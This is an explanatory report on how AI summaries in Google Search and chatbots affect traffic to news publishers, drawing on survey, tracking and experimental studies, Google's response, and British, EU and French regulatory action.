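Other reasons for avoiding news are much more common. Among people who avoid it at least occasionally, 39% say it puts them in a bad mood, 31% feel worn out by the amount, and 30% say there is too much coverage of war and conflict. Summaries could help with the amount, but a shorter report of an air strike is probably no less upsetting. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* has an app, Kompakt, with a button that filters out difficult stories. That may keep some people reading, but it can also hide important news from them.

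## What AI answers do to publishers' traffic and to search

Newspapers can earn money from readers who reach their sites through search. Advertisers pay a small sum for each page view, some visitors sign up for a newsletter, and a few eventually subscribe. Suppose, for illustration, that a million visits from search bring in £10,000 of advertising, and that one visitor in 5,000 takes out a £100 subscription, which adds £20,000. If the search page answers people's questions and a third of them no longer visit the newspaper's site, the newspaper loses about £10,000, even if the answers came from its own reporting. A chatbot can have the same effect when people ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into Google.

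Publishers lose less if the missing visitors only wanted a quick fact and would never have subscribed. The Digital News Report 2025 records publishers' worries about lost visits, but it is an audience survey and cannot measure traffic.

### How often people say they click

In 2026 the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to the original source when they got news from chatbots, search engines or social media.

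| Source of news | Always or often click (all respondents) | Always or often click (users only) | Use it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 42% | 9% |
| Search engines | 19% | 44% | about 43% |
| Social media | 17% | 36% | about 47% |

The institute published the 9% figure. The other two figures in the last column come from dividing the share of all respondents who click by the share of users who click.

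The 4% is the share of everyone surveyed, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, though some press reports have presented it as the share of chatbot users who click. The two chatbot figures are consistent, since 42% of 9% is about 4%. People who get news from chatbots report clicking about as readily as people who get it from search, but there are far fewer of them.

These answers are little help in estimating the number of visits, because they don't show how often people use each service. The Reuters Institute also warns against comparing the users of each service too closely, because the groups are quite different. The share of chatbot users who say they always or often click ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

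Among people who clicked through from chatbots, 51% wanted more detail, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to click to verify a story or learn about its source. If chatbots become more reliable, they could send publishers fewer readers, because people would have less to check.

AI answers on search pages reach many more people than chatbots do. In the six-country survey for the *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54% of respondents said they had seen one in the previous week, while 6% had used generative AI to get news. About a third of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked on the links in them, but recorded behaviour suggests the real rate is much lower.

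### A fall of a third in search traffic

Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, gave the Reuters Institute data on more than 2,500 sites. Visits to these sites from Google's ordinary search results fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States.

AI answers are an obvious possible cause of the fall in traffic, but the fall alone isn't enough to tell how much of it they caused. The US held a presidential election in November 2024, and people search for news more than usual during elections, so American sites would probably have lost some visits a year later anyway. Google also changes how it ranks sites, and people have been moving to social media and video. The share of people who are very or extremely interested in news also dropped by 13 percentage points between 2021 and 2026.

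In the institute's survey, the share of people who mainly reach online news through search was unchanged among older respondents in 2026 and fell by 3 percentage points among under-35s. If nearly as many people still start with a search engine but visits from search have fallen by a third, people are probably searching for news less often or clicking less when they do. Only the second explanation would suggest that AI answers are a cause, and telling the two apart requires data on individual searches.

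### Recorded clicks with and without a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 Americans who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. Pew's researchers repeated the searches in April, and 18% produced an AI summary.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session, which Pew defined as leaving the browser for at least five seconds, on a page with a summary (26%) than on a page without one (16%).

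The pages with and without AI summaries came from different kinds of search, however. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants to go to Facebook and will click through regardless of what else is on the page. Someone who asks how tall Everest is may not have needed to click even before AI summaries existed, because Google had long answered simple questions on its search page.

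Pew's researchers later tested this explanation in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). The difference in clicks remained after their statistical model accounted for the length of each search, whether it was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how readily each person clicked in general. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were about half as high when a summary was present, and the gap narrowed as searches became longer. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference, because the searches could differ in ways the model leaves out.

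Sorting the pages also introduced some error, because a search repeated in April may not produce what the participant saw in March. If those errors were random, they made the two groups look more alike, so the true difference was larger than the measured one.

Pew's study covers every kind of search, and news sites accounted for only about 5% of the links in both AI summaries and ordinary results. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both.

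### An experiment that hid the summaries

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to install a Chrome extension that randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search.

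Participants used the extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. In the first two groups, more than 95% said afterwards that they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure, so knowing what the experiment was about can have affected few people's behaviour. Those two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered an AI Overview.

| Searches in the April 2026 draft | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
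|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other sites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click, where Google produced an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Agarwal and Sen later reported a revised figure of 39.8%. Their study used an extension to hide overviews from one of two groups. When Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the two groups clicked at similar rates, as they should if the method works.

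The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. This doesn't prove that moving an overview down the page would prevent the loss of clicks, because Google decides where to put each one, and the lower ones may appear for different kinds of searches.

Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches people made or in their clicks on advertisements, although they measured advertising clicks less precisely. People who never saw the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. This is surprising for a feature meant to save time, and suggests that the extra clicks took little effort.

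The 38% applies only to searches with an AI Overview. Across all searches, the figures in the table imply a loss of about 15%, from roughly 0.64 clicks per search without the overviews to 0.54 with them. This loss is less than half of the 33% fall in Chartbeat's data. The comparison is rough, because Chartbeat follows publishers worldwide and the experiment covered every kind of website that Americans visited on desktop computers. Google had also begun showing AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, so part of their effect was already present in November 2024, when Chartbeat's comparison begins. AI Overviews therefore probably explain some but not all of the fall in publishers' search traffic.

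News sites may have lost less traffic this way than other sites, because Google still mostly left AI Overviews off searches for hard news when the Reuters Institute published its 2026 report. The articles most at risk are therefore explainers, health advice, recipes and product reviews, which many news publishers also produce and which can attract readers for years.

The experiment covered only desktop computers. The effect could be larger on phones, where a summary fills more of the screen.

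### Google's reply

Google disputes that its summaries are reducing traffic to websites. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (August 2025) that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She also argued that outside reports of dramatic falls relied on flawed methods, isolated examples or losses that predated the AI features. The Decoder, a news site about AI, pointed out that Google did not release detailed traffic or click figures to support this.

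Reid's claim about total clicks could be true even if each AI Overview reduces clicks to websites, because people might be searching more, as she says they are. The experiment found no sign that AI Overviews caused people to search more, but it lasted only two weeks, and people may take longer to form new habits.

Even if total clicks are stable, news publishers, such as those in Chartbeat's data, could be losing a lot of traffic. Reid herself says that users are moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, and that some sites are losing traffic while others gain it.

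Reid also argues that the remaining clicks are more valuable. She says Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year before, meaning clicks where the user doesn't quickly return to the search page. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits from people who wanted a quick fact, the visitors who still came should have stayed longer on average. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between the groups in time spent on the sites or in how often people left immediately. So the visits publishers lost were probably about as valuable as the ones they kept.

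### Other services between publishers and readers

AI Mode goes further than AI Overviews by splitting a question into several searches, writing a single answer from the results, and letting the user ask follow-up questions. In the experiment, people in the AI Mode group visited far fewer outside sites than the control group. But many of them left the study, and some installed other software to avoid AI Mode, so those who stayed probably liked it more than most people would. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this result as exploratory.

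In May 2026 Google combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search product, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The experiment's data predate this change, so its main result describes the earlier design, with a summary above a list of links. The traffic losses could be larger if more searches turn into conversations.

Publishers also depend on feeds that choose stories for people before they search. One of these, Google Discover, reached 27% of respondents in the 2025 survey, and the Reuters Institute found that its use had grown by 2026. Yet Reach, which owns many British newspapers, told investors that its traffic from Discover had fallen by 46% in the second half of 2025. Its chief executive, Piers North, said the feed was prioritizing videos and posts by ordinary users. Even without writing its own answers, a feed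 can send fewer people to newspapers while gaining users.

Aggregators that people install, such as the American app NewsBreak, differ somewhat because their users have at least decided to look for news. Both kinds of service use software to decide which publishers people see, and some now rewrite the news as well. Alerts from news apps are one of the few ways publishers can reach readers directly, but Apple used AI to shorten them on iPhones. One summary, displayed under the BBC's name, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

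### Licensing and the right to opt out

Publishers expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, according to a survey of media leaders published by the Reuters Institute in early 2026. That averages about 17% a year, half the rate Chartbeat recorded the year before. Publishers therefore seem to expect the decline to slow, or to think part of the recent fall was temporary.

Some publishers have licensed their work to AI companies. The *Financial Times* and News Corp signed agreements with OpenAI in 2024. Agarwal and Sen argue that such payments can replace lost advertising income but not the chance to win subscribers and learn what readers want. In the example of a million visits, a licence that covered only advertising would replace a third of the income. Small publishers have little power to negotiate, so most of the money may go to large ones.

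On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, arguing that publishers can ask for a better price if they are able to withhold their content. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also lets publishers stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its AI models. Google has until early March 2027 to comply in full.

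The order also requires Google to credit publishers with clear links. Google must also give them detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Those figures could settle some arguments about traffic, at least for the publishers who receive them.

On the day of the British order, Google announced an opt-out for publishers worldwide and said that using it would not affect their ordinary search rankings. If a newspaper opts out, Google can still write a summary from other sites, and it will still appear above the newspaper's link. The newspaper loses its place in the summary and may get few of its lost visits back. If most publishers opted out together, Google would have less material for its summaries and more reason to pay, but each publisher is better off waiting for the others to opt out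 first.

The European Commission, which opened an investigation into Google's AI search features in December 2025, has been examining this problem. Stanciuc reported that in July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to, with answers due by 28 August.

France drew particular attention because AI Overviews arrived there late, on 22 July 2026. Within three weeks, a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October, five more organisations, representing magazines, specialist titles, online news sites and digital marketing businesses, announced a complaint to the European Commission.

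The French publisher groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. French data could be unusually informative, because researchers could compare traffic before and after AI Overviews' known French launch date with traffic in countries that already had the feature. The complaint adds to the European Commission's existing investigation, which could end in binding changes to Google's search pages or a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue.
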